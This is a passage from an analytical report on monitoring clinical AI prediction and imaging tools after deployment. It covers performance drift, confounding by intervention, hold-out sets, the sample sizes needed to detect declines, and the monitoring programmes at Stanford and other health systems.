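Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic and found no significant change between 2016 and 2018. But the value had already dropped from about 18.4% to 15.7% between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt American hospitals, so something else probably contributed. A check in spring 2020 would have given the VA a chance to identify it, but the researchers did their analysis between January 2023 and December 2024.

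### Tools that stayed stable

A model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays performed about the same over its first months of use. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, tested it at 12 Minnesota hospitals, which began running it in November 2020. The AUROC was 0.70 both in the first week (683 images) and in weeks 8 to 19 (5,335 images). Across four consecutive groups of the later images, it was 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74.

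The paper describes performance as unchanged over 19 weeks, although it gives no results for weeks two to seven. The four groups averaged only about 65 images from infected patients each, so the estimates are imprecise and a modest decline could easily have gone unnoticed. For the group with an AUROC of 0.66, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.74.

The model's performance was also stable but disappointing. Before launch, its AUROC had been 0.80 on images from the same health system and above 0.95 on public image collections. Its live performance was lower from the first week, so drift over the following months did not cause the gap. One possible reason is that the live test included only patients whose infection status was unknown or who had tested negative so far. The model worked better in severe disease, and the earlier images may have included more very ill patients.

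*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in Amsterdam of a model that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. The model ran on 3,035 emergency visits between October 2021 and September 2022, with its predictions hidden from doctors. The researchers plotted its monthly performance on control charts, which mark the limits of normal month-to-month variation. The average AUROC was 0.78, and no month fell outside the limits, even though COVID-19 rules kept changing and the share of patients admitted to hospital fell.

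This is good evidence that performance did not collapse, but weaker evidence that it did not decline slowly. Each month had only about 250 visits, about 34 of them with a positive culture. The monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without crossing a limit, so one bad month would have looked like chance.

Whether a tool counts as stable can also depend on the measure. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals, then tested them on records up to 2021. The AUROCs did not change significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and the shifts did not significantly change the models' estimated benefit. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic. The test only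 simulated deployment, and several of the researchers work for Dedalus, a health software company.

*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model used at an American cancer centre to predict which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 30 days. Its performance on live data was consistent with earlier tests. Its developers also tracked early signs of trouble, because they had to wait 30 days to learn whether a prediction was right.

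### Imaging tools and changes in the data

Imaging models can be sensitive to changes in the equipment and software that produce the images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI in the British screening programme. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The team then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The new data differed enough from the old that the AI's threshold needed recalibration, so a hospital relying on the retrospective result alone would have started with the wrong setting.

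Software updates can also affect how well a model performs. *The impact of updated imaging software* examines breast-cancer models that use ultrasound measurements of how stiff a lump is. After an update to the imaging software, some models performed well and others poorly. The study used past images, so it does not show that any hospital missed a cancer. It does suggest that a hospital should retest its own model after an update, since another model's success is little evidence that its own will still work.

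Deployed models sometimes receive incomplete or mismatched data. Stanford ran 12 models silently to predict laboratory results, and *DEPLOYR* reports that their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than in tests on past records. Some data in the research database were not accessible in live use, and some fields did not match those in the training data. *From compute to care* describes similar problems with an early warning system at an academic hospital. During silent testing, the team found faults in the model and its data feeds, and it made numerous corrections before launch.

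Faults like these are easiest to correct before clinicians use the output. Published accounts of a feed that broke after a tool was in use are rare. The clearest example is the two Mayo Clinic radiology algorithms that stopped receiving scans.

### Three failures that need different checks

A tool may never have worked well at a hospital, may have worked and then gotten worse, or may have lost the data it needs. A hospital that runs only one kind of check can miss the other problems.

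| Failure | Example | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Never worked well locally | First Epic sepsis model at Michigan | Local evaluation before launch, using a clinical definition of sepsis |
| Declined after launch | Veterans Affairs risk score | Regular checks of positive predictive value and outcome frequency against a fixed baseline |
| Data feed broke | Two radiology algorithms at Mayo Clinic | Weekly count of runs and missing inputs |

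A hospital evaluating a tool before launch needs an absolute standard to judge it against. Michigan's team could recognise an AUROC of 0.63 as poor because it had Epic's figures for comparison. A hospital also has to decide how many false alarms its staff can handle, since no vendor can decide that for it.

To detect a decline, a hospital needs a baseline from its own launch period. The baseline should record how common the outcome was and which patients the tool covered, because changes in these explain most of the change in the VA score and nearly all of the jump in VSAIL's figures. Even with a baseline, a fall in measured performance can mean the tool is working, if staff act on its alerts and prevent the outcome.

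Counting how often a model runs and how many inputs are missing is the easiest of these checks, but it would not have revealed the problems with the first Epic model, which produced plenty of scores. It is still worth doing, because Kopanitsa found at the Russian centre that changes in the availability and timing of data were more strongly linked to worsening performance than changes in the patients were.

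### Why no overall failure rate exists

A hospital cannot use these studies to estimate how likely its own tools are to fail. The published cases are not a representative sample, because researchers chose which tools to study and a study's results can affect whether journals publish it (publication bias).

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 hospitals each monitor one tool and 10 of the tools decline in performance, a true rate of 10%. If half of the declines and a tenth of the stable results appear in journals, readers will see 5 declines among 14 studies, or 36%. If embarrassed hospitals instead publish only 1 of the declines but 18 of the stable results, readers will see 1 decline among 19 studies, or about 5%.

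The published results could be biased in either direction. A popular product that performs badly makes a striking paper, while a hospital that finds a fault in its own tool may repair it without telling anyone. Several of the findings of stable performance, including those from Amsterdam and Germany, come from people who built the tool. Kopanitsa excluded tools that had been retrained or had their thresholds changed, which makes sense for studying drift but leaves out hospitals that noticed a problem and fixed it. Hospitals that never check their tools are also missing from the published evidence because they have no results to report.

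Much of the evidence also comes from the pandemic, when patients and hospital routines changed unusually fast. Kopanitsa, Kolla and colleagues, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues all cite the Epic sepsis model's well-known troubles as background, which adds to the impression that failure is common. A reader of all three papers could mistake one model for several. El Arab and colleagues similarly warn that the 25 reviews they examined may include the same studies, and they found little mature evidence from tools in routine care.

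Even with a complete set of results, calculating a national failure rate would require an agreed definition of failure, because the answer can depend on the measure used. The German sepsis models had acceptable AUROCs but their calibration shifted, while the VA score's positive predictive value fell but its sensitivity did not. The calculation would also require a list of the tools in use and a common follow-up period, neither of which exists.

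A rate for a single product is more realistic. Epic knows which hospitals run its second sepsis model, so researchers could randomly sample those hospitals and calculate the same measures for the same months at each hospital.

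## Why performance is hard to measure once a tool is in use

A hospital with enough analysts and full access to a tool's scores can still misjudge how well the tool works. One reason is confounding by intervention, in which a correct alert looks like a false alarm because treatment prevents the predicted event.

The deterioration alert in the earlier example flagged 100 of 1,000 patients during a silent trial and caught 40 of the 50 who deteriorated. Suppose the hospital then shows the alerts to staff, and treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of those 40. For the same 1,000 patients, the results would be:

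| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% (20 of 30) and positive predictive value from 40% to 20% (20 of 100), even though the model is unchanged and 20 patients are better off. An analyst who saw only the percentages might recommend switching the alert off.

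A risk score estimates what would happen to a patient if no one used the score. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that developers derive the predictions before anyone acts on them, so acting on them effectively can make them inaccurate.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used a published deterioration model to simulate how far successful treatment can lower a model's measured performance. Among patients whom the model flagged but nobody had treated, they relabelled a share as treated and then erased a share of the bad outcomes. As they raised both shares towards 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. A good model appeared to rank patients backwards because the simulated treatment had saved most of those with the highest scores.

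A model can also look accurate while it harms people. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, some will die for lack of it, and their deaths will seem to confirm the predictions. A steady AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, is therefore not proof of safety. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes when such harm occurs and finds that a lower AUROC after deployment may even be a sign of benefit.

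Retraining can build the distortion into the model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Doctors may prescribe statins to patients with high scores, which lowers their risk. A new model trained on those patients' records would underestimate the risk of similar people, and doctors who trusted it might not prescribe them statins.

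### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct remedy is to hide the alerts for a random group of patients, known as a hold-out set, and measure accuracy only in that group. The model still scores these patients. If the hospital hid the alerts for 500 of the 1,000 patients, about 25 of the 500 would deteriorate and the model would have flagged about 20 of them, giving the true sensitivity of 80%.

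A hold-out comparison, in which the tool's alerts are withheld for some patients, assumes that staff treat those patients as if the tool did not exist. Nurses who have learned from earlier alerts what to look for might spot the same signs unaided. A doctor who has come to rely on the tool might take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

The ethical objection to withholding a tool's scores is that some patients will miss a warning that could have helped them. Chislett and colleagues think how strong this objection is depends on the tool. SPARRA, a Scottish score, estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year. General practitioners weigh it alongside many other factors, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. Epic's sepsis model updates every 15 minutes for people already in hospital, and prompt treatment may save their lives. Chislett and colleagues argue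 that withholding its scores would grossly violate research ethics even if patients consented, because it would be wrong to ask such vulnerable patients for consent.

The main reply is that giving every patient a score also does harm. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, point out that a score gets worse for everyone if nobody updates it or if developers update it with distorted records, while a hold-out set limits the harm to a few patients. They prove that the total harm from a well-sized hold-out set grows in proportion to the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large would have about four times the harm, or half as much per person. The proof assumes, among other things, that risks drift over time and that a more accurate score does more good.

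The two papers, both of which Louis Aslett and James Liley worked on, disagree less than they might seem to. The reply is strongest for a score that covers a large population and guides slow, preventive care. It is much weaker for one hospital checking its sepsis alert, because patients who go without the alert could die that night.

Both arguments also assume that the tool helps, and often nobody has shown that. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many AI early warning systems fail to reduce deaths. Chislett and colleagues accept that a tool's benefit may really be uncertain when a hospital first deploys it, which makes that the easiest time to justify withholding it from some patients.

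### Short randomised deployments

A hospital can take advantage of that uncertainty by introducing the tool ward by ward, in random order, until every ward has it. The wards still waiting provide the comparison. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and one team used it to study a score for emergency admissions in Welsh general practice.

Randomised tests can be quick. NYU Langone runs them as part of its normal operations, and *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes using them to compare EHR alert designs. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* reports that the health system completed ten tests within a year, at an annual cost of $350,000. These included tests of changes to a prompt about quitting smoking and to telephone scripts, which are far easier to randomise ethically than a sepsis alert.

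A short trial measures the tool's benefit only during the weeks it runs, and the hospital has to assume that the result still holds later. But a conventional trial takes a year or more, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, and by then the model may be out of date. The definition of the outcome can also change, as the definition of sepsis did in 2016.

Comparing patients' outcomes before and after launch avoids randomisation, but the result is hard to interpret. A hospital that introduces an alert after an unusually bad winter will probably see fewer deaths the next year even if the alert has no effect. Ansari and colleagues note that an accurate model may also fail to reduce deaths, because staff may distrust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

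### Adjusting for treatment

A hospital that will not withhold alerts can try to estimate what would have happened without them. Ansari and colleagues derive corrections for several measures. For positive predictive value (PPV), the correction is

true PPV = observed PPV − (tool's effect on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged).

In the example, the alert flagged 10% of patients and reduced deterioration by 20 patients in 1,000, an effect of −2 percentage points. The corrected value is 20% − (−2% ÷ 10%) = 40%, which matches the silent trial.

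The hospital would find it hard to know that the alert prevented 20 cases. If it estimated ten, it would get 30% and wrongly conclude that the model had declined. To estimate the number, analysts need to know how much the treatment helps and how its use changed after launch. They also have to assume, with no way to test it, that the data include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. For example, a nurse may call a doctor because a patient looks grey and never write that down.

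Ansari and colleagues' method handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while many ward scores update throughout the day. It recovered the true figures in simulations, but simulated patients have undocumented symptoms only if the researchers add them.

Another approach is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment, since treatment can't have changed their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can reveal a change in calibration if, among patients with the same score, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how those patients would have fared untreated. It can also work if doctors tend to treat the sicker patients, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

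Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat the sickest, so only 12% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If this eight-point gap stays constant, a rise from 12% to 17% among the untreated means that the whole group's underlying risk has also risen by five points. But if doctors start to trust the score more and leave only the healthiest patients untreated, the rate among the untreated could fall to 8% even though the underlying risk hasn't changed.

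Clinicians' trust in a tool also reduces the evidence available for monitoring it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Monitoring took much longer to detect a change concentrated in high-risk patients, because so few of them went untreated. On real records of nausea and vomiting after surgery, the monitoring method raised an alarm during the coronavirus pandemic about a model that was not retrained, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

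Monitoring that ignores treatment gives erratic results. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a score for unplanned readmissions, with follow-up appointments as the treatment. When performance declined for all patients, a check that did not adjust for treatment raised an alarm soonest, partly because the score's effect had already lowered its positive predictive value. In other simulations, this check was among the slowest. Randomising the appointments helped to detect changes in patients who received one but delayed detection in those who did not, because there were fewer of them to observe.

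### Late, missing and substitute outcomes

All these methods require knowing each patient's outcome, which statisticians call the label. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well it predicts five-day survival, as an early warning while the hospital waits for the 30-day outcomes. That would probably catch a broken laboratory feed, but it could miss a change in care after patients go home.

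Hospitals never receive some labels, for instance when a discharged patient falls ill again and goes to another hospital. The tool can also influence who gets a definitive test, a problem known as verification bias. If doctors order scans mainly for flagged patients, they will find most of the disease that the tool caught and little of what it missed, so its sensitivity will look too high. The deterioration alert had the opposite problem, and a hospital could have both at once.

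A hospital can use a substitute label when the true one is late or expensive. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that substitutes can be inaccurate or become less reliable over time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that automatically takes its labels from radiology reports, much like the one an American radiologist described to Chow and colleagues. When a label differs from the imaging tool's output, local staff can inspect the case and return a verified answer.

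Those human checks matter because, when a finding is rare, even a small error rate in the labels can produce as many false cases as real ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the imaging tool finds all 20 without a false alarm. If the labelling software reads those 20 reports correctly but mistakes 2% of the other 980 for bleeds, it adds about 20 false cases, and the imaging tool appears to have missed about half of all bleeds.

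### Watching inputs instead of outcomes

A hospital can avoid waiting for labels by comparing the model's current inputs with its inputs at launch. Inputs that staff recorded before they saw the alert are also free of confounding by intervention, because the treatment that followed cannot have changed them. Dolin and colleagues recommend formal tests for the comparison. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of patients' ages at launch and now.

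This approach assumes that a change in a model's inputs is a fair guide to a change in its accuracy. If a hospital opens a ward for older people, patients' ages and blood results will shift sharply, but a model trained on plenty of older patients may work as well as before. Dolin and colleagues call this covariate shift. They distinguish it from concept drift, in which the same inputs come to predict different outcomes. If a new treatment makes a certain blood result less dangerous, the model will overestimate risk even though its inputs haven't changed, and a test of inputs alone will miss the error.

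With enough patients, a test will also detect differences too small to matter. If ages have a standard deviation of 18 years and each period has 20,000 admissions, a difference of six months in average age is statistically significant. Testing many inputs also makes false alarms more likely. One of the Epic models that Stanford audited had 46 inputs. If an analyst tested each at the 5% level and the inputs were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁶, or about 91%. Dolin and colleagues sensibly treat a shift in inputs as a reason to test performance, not as evidence that it has fallen.

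A hospital can also check an imaging tool by comparing its results with those of other models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) uses a group of models to estimate how much confidence to place in each result from a bleed detector, without labels or access to the detector's internal workings. The method picked out doubtful cases for radiologists to review, and the paper proposes also using it to track performance over time. But agreement between models would be weaker evidence than a diagnosis, because models trained on similar scans can make the same mistake.

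### False alarms from repeated checks

Measured performance varies by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding when a drop is real. Dolin and colleagues frame this decision as a hypothesis test. The hospital first chooses the largest drop since launch that it will tolerate, such as five percentage points. If the new results would be unlikely with a true drop of that size or smaller, it concludes that performance has declined too far. The hospital can instead test against a fixed minimum, such as a sensitivity of 75%.

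A statistical test for declining performance can raise a false alarm (a type I error) or miss a real decline (a type II error). Missed declines are easy to overlook because a "not significant" result looks reassuring. With few patients, that result may mean only that the hospital had too little data to detect a decline.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose an analyst tests new results every month against a fixed standard, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tool's performance exactly meets the standard all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

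1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. The hospital could reduce the chance of a false alarm at each test to about 0.4%, which would keep the yearly risk near 5%, but each test would then be much less likely to detect a real decline.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart handles this better. It adds up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes, so chance errors tend to cancel out while a small, persistent error accumulates. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues set the chart's limits so that the risk of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period was 10%, however often someone checked it. In their simulations, the actual risk was higher when the chart had only a small baseline, as it likely would at a hospital with a new tool.

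### How many patients a reliable check needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its alert's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Only patients who deteriorate count towards sensitivity, so the sample size is the number of deteriorations needed in each of the two periods:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

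Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 comes from the 5% test, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With the hospital's figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290.

If 5% of patients deteriorate, as in the example, a hospital needs about 5,800 admissions in each period to observe 290 deteriorations. The same formula gives the time needed to detect larger and smaller drops in performance.

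| Fall in sensitivity | Deteriorations needed per period | Time at 25 a month | Time at 5 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | About 80 | 3 months | 16 months |
| 80% to 70% | About 290 | 1 year | Nearly 5 years |
| 80% to 75% | About 1,090 | 3.6 years | 18 years |

The smaller hospital would need nearly five years of baseline data and nearly five more years of data after the drop in performance. Few tools will stay unchanged for that long. If the hospital tested against a fixed standard of 80% instead of its own baseline, it would need only about 140 deteriorations, but collecting them would still take more than two years. Either way, it would miss one in five real drops of this size.

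Waiting can harm patients. Over 290 deteriorations, an alert with a sensitivity of 70% misses about 29 more patients than one with a sensitivity of 80%. At the larger hospital, those extra misses would occur within a year, before the hospital could be reasonably sure that anything was wrong.

These calculations also assume that the hospital can measure the tool's true sensitivity in each period, but confounding by intervention prevents this. Withholding alerts for some patients would solve that problem but make the sample much smaller. If the larger hospital withheld alerts for 10% of patients, it would have 2.5 usable deteriorations a month and would need nearly ten years to collect 290. This greatly weakens the case for withholding alerts at a single hospital, because patients would bear the risk and the hospital would learn very little.

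Any hospital has the same difficulty when it checks particular groups of patients. A group that accounts for a fifth of the larger hospital's deteriorations has five a month, so detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% in that group would take nearly five years. Testing five groups, each at the 1% level to limit false alarms, would require about 430 deteriorations per group, or about seven years of data. Overall sensitivity is not a substitute because a ten-point fall in that one group alone would lower it only from 80% to 78%, and confirming such a small change would take more than 20 years.

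More efficient methods can help somewhat. In their readmission simulations, Feng and colleagues found that checking for overconfident risk predictions within groups of patients detected declines in model performance more reliably than checking predictive values. Alarms from this method are harder to interpret, though, because the model may have been poorly calibrated from the start. Dolin and colleagues suggest labeling only the most informative cases, which saves effort when labels take a lot of work to produce. This does not help a hospital that already labels every case of patient deterioration but has very few of them.

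Pooling data helps more. Twenty hospitals with five deteriorations a month each would together reach 290 in about three months. The combined result could show that a product's performance had declined across the group, but it could easily hide a fault at one hospital.

A small hospital can still detect a large drop in sensitivity by itself. It would need only about 20 deteriorations to detect a fall from 80% to 40%, which would take four months at five a month. It can also review every missed case, since at 80% sensitivity the alert would miss only about one patient a month. A single chart isn't enough to estimate the miss rate, but it may show that the model never received the patient's blood results.

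## Monitoring programmes that health systems have built

A few health systems run standing programmes to monitor their AI tools, despite the cost and the small number of patients included in each check. Few reports describe what these programmes have found, although there is plenty of advice on how to build one. Most of the reports come from the academic medical centres that built the programmes.

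### Plenty of frameworks, few reports of use

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) identified 19 governance frameworks after screening more than 10,000 records. These documents set out who should make which decisions about AI in a health system, and how. Sixteen of the 19 call for maintenance and monitoring, but only six came from original research.

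The reviewers also scored each framework from 1 to 7 on "implementability", which covers feasibility, barriers, resources and whether the framework would work elsewhere. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less. A 2024 framework from the World Health Organization scored 77% overall but only 2 out of 7 for implementability.

The score measures how much information a document gives about putting the framework into practice, so a framework with a low score can still be usable. Duke University's health system was already using its framework when it published it in 2022, and that framework also scored 2. A hospital that wanted to copy it would have to work out much of the staffing and cost for itself. One of the two frameworks that scored above 3 came from UW Health in Wisconsin, which scored 6.

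Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reach a similar view from an overlapping set of documents. They report 35 frameworks in their abstract but describe 29 articles in their results. Monitoring was among the topics these articles covered most. The advice is ambitious, though, and includes a system that logs and audits a tool's accuracy and bias in real time. Most of the frameworks assume a large academic centre with specialists in data science, statistics and hospital IT.

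They propose a scale with five levels, from "Initial/Ad Hoc" to "Leading", so that a hospital can choose a target that suits its resources. This is sensible, but the scale describes a hospital's procedures, and nobody has yet shown that hospitals at higher levels catch more faults. IHI suggests a minimum for every hospital, whatever its resources: a fixed monitoring schedule, named measures in an agreed format, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep using the tool.

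Research on monitoring methods also draws little on hospital practice. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources on how to monitor clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline, which contained little advice on which statistics to use. Most sources relied on familiar measures such as AUROC and sensitivity with little justification. Luis and colleagues, who ran the British trial of a monitoring service, found few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation.

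### Does silence mean that nobody is checking?

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch.

Yesil takes this to mean that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, which goes well beyond the finding. A paper submitted three months after a launch cannot describe a year of oversight, and a journal article about a model's accuracy may not mention the committee that reviews it. The finding also concerns clinicians, and a data scientist could have been checking one of these tools every week without any doctor taking part. Yesil's article does not name the review, so readers cannot look up which deployments it covered or how long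 each had been running.

*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a scoping review of how clinical staff take part in AI projects, found that papers report this involvement inconsistently and often selectively, which makes it hard to tell how long it continued. So while the 12 studies are decent evidence that researchers don't write about oversight after launch, they are weak evidence about whether hospitals do it, and someone would have to ask the 12 hospitals to find out.

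### Stanford Health Care

Stanford has published more about its monitoring than most health systems. Before a tool is in use, a governance group assesses its usefulness, its ethical effects and the monitoring it will need, according to Stanford Health Care's *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably*. The reviewers include doctors, nurses, lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists, and a group of patients and relatives advises them. The assessment method is free for other hospitals to use. According to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024), the method's developers had noticed that providers who buy AI tools off the shelf often lack an effective way to monitor them.

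Keyes and colleagues divide the monitoring of a tool after launch into system integrity, performance and impact. They built the framework around a duty to act when a tool goes wrong, so each tool's monitoring plan must name who has to respond to a change and what steps they should take.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises how Stanford divides the work. The details below deserve some caution because the account is secondhand and OwnYourAI sells AI consulting.

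| Kind of monitoring | What staff track | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Uptime, delays, errors, outages, data connections | Data and software engineers |
| Performance | Positive predictive value, drift, agreement with human-labelled cases | Data scientists and informaticists |
| Impact | Use of the tool, adherence to the workflow, user feedback, results | Business analysts and the tool's business owner |

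The table assigns each kind of fault to people who can fix it. An engineer can repair a broken laboratory feed but has no authority to tell a clinic to change how it follows up patients. The arrangement also addresses the problem that interviewees described elsewhere, in which each profession assumed that another was checking. It creates a new risk, because one fault can involve more than one group. If a laboratory changes its units, the engineers may see a working feed while the data scientists see a failing model, and they have to talk to each other to find the cause.

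Monitoring led Stanford to change the workflow around a model for peripheral artery disease (PAD), in which narrowed arteries restrict blood flow, usually to the legs. The model classifies patients by risk so that clinicians can investigate those who may have the disease, and one measure of its impact is how many of these patients are investigated. Analysts and the business owner review such figures under the general scheme. The process measures for the PAD model fell short of the required thresholds. After Stanford changed the workflow, the rate of investigation improved, according to OwnYourAI, which gives neither the thresholds nor the size of the improvement.

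Checks on the model's accuracy would probably have missed this problem, and retraining the model would have been wasted effort.

OwnYourAI counts 12 deployments with monitoring plans. One is a language model that screens for inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. A review after launch led Stanford to expand its use beyond the pilot. The summary also mentions retiring tools that perform badly, but it names none that Stanford has retired.

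#### Choosing the thresholds

Stanford's plans reportedly use an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for performance, presumably relative to an expected value. For the deterioration alert in the earlier example, with a positive predictive value of 40%, the band would run from 30% to 50%. An upper limit is useful because a sudden improvement can mean that the tool is now running on a different group of patients or that the hospital has changed how it records the outcome.

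The same band is much less suitable for other measures. If an alert's baseline sensitivity were 80%, the lower limit would be 60%. Sensitivity could fall to 65%, so that the alert missed 15 more of every 100 patients who deteriorate, without crossing that limit. For a baseline AUROC of 0.82, the lower limit would be about 0.62, slightly below that of the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan. A hospital that used the band for every measure would therefore tolerate a model that ranks patients only slightly better than chance.

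If the band is narrow enough to flag a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, most alarms would be due to chance, because even the larger hospital in the earlier calculations would need more than three years to confirm a fall that small. The limit therefore has to depend on both how many cases the hospital sees and how much harm it is willing to accept.

Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, reports that Stanford tracks how often clinicians accept or override alerts from a model that predicts which laboratory tests are unnecessary. This impact measure is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a rise in overrides could mean that the model has become worse or that the ward is busy. Stanford also collects clinicians' comments, which help distinguish between these explanations.

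#### What Stanford has that others may lack

*DEPLOYR* describes a platform for running Stanford's own models inside the Epic record system, with a module that tracks each model's performance and a dashboard that displays it. Stanford's medical school operates the research side of the platform and its health system operates the clinical side, an arrangement unavailable to a community hospital, which has no research arm.

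Executive sponsorship and executives' active participation in governance committees are critical, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), which reports on a January 2026 webinar with Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that effort and cost are a difficulty for health systems with fewer resources, and that data-driven monitoring is hard to fit into a complex organisation whose departments have conflicting priorities and define success differently. With the PAD model, for example, a vascular clinic might see more referrals as a success, while a general practice sees the extra appointments as a burden. Somebody has to decide before launch which result counts, because this disagreement can't be resolved with statistics.

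### Several models judging the same scan

Researchers at Stanford have also developed a way to check an imaging tool one scan at a time. Five other models analyse the same scan as the deployed tool, and the share whose results match the tool's indicates how far to trust its result. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, tested this ensemble method on nearly 3,000 head scans, using a tool that detects bleeding in or around the brain.

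The five models differ in design, which makes them less likely to make the same mistakes. If the deployed tool reports a bleed and all five models also find one, agreement is 100%, and the radiologist can have more confidence in the result. If only one does, agreement is 20%, and the radiologist has reason to look again or ask a colleague. Because the method uses only the scan and the tool's output, it works even when a vendor discloses nothing about its model.

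How much the warnings helped depended on whether the tool had reported a bleed. When it had, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were, and the gains clearly outweighed the false alarms. When it reported no bleed, warnings brought modest gains if bleeds were common, but if bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed any improvement.

To see why, suppose the tool misses 10% of bleeds and never reports one that isn't there. Suppose also that low agreement flags 60% of the missed bleeds, but also 10% of the scans without a bleed.

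| Scans with a bleed, out of 1,000 | Bleeds the tool misses | Misses flagged | Clear scans flagged | False alarms per miss flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 18 | 70 | About 4 |
| 20 | 2 | About 1 | 98 | About 80 |

A radiologist might accept four extra looks to find one missed bleed, but probably not 80. Fang and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to set the warning threshold according to the setting and how common the disease is there. An emergency department that scans everyone with a headache would need a stricter threshold than a trauma centre.

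The method fails worst when the models share errors. If the tool and the five other models each missed 10% of bleeds independently, all six would miss the same bleed only once in a million. But if half of each model's misses were the same very faint bleeds, all six would miss one bleed in 20, and the radiologist would see 100% agreement that those scans were clear. Fang and colleagues found that the method tends to fail on cases that are also hard for people, such as very subtle bleeds and features that closely resemble bleeding. Full agreement could therefore reassure a radiologist when a careful second look is most valuable.

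The method's performance levelled off after its five models had trained on about a quarter of the available data, and four or five models worked best. A hospital still needs a new set of labelled scans for every abnormality it wants to check, and the people and computers to train the models. The results also differed by patients' sex, age and race. The researchers attribute this to some groups being scarce in the training data or to differences between the training and test patients.

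To monitor the tool over time, a department could plot the weekly share of scans with low agreement. A jump would be a useful early warning, and radiologists wouldn't have to label any scans to detect it. A flat line would be less informative, since a new scanner might cause all six models to make the same errors. The five extra models can also drift, so the department would have to monitor them as well.

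### Duke, Vanderbilt and other American programmes

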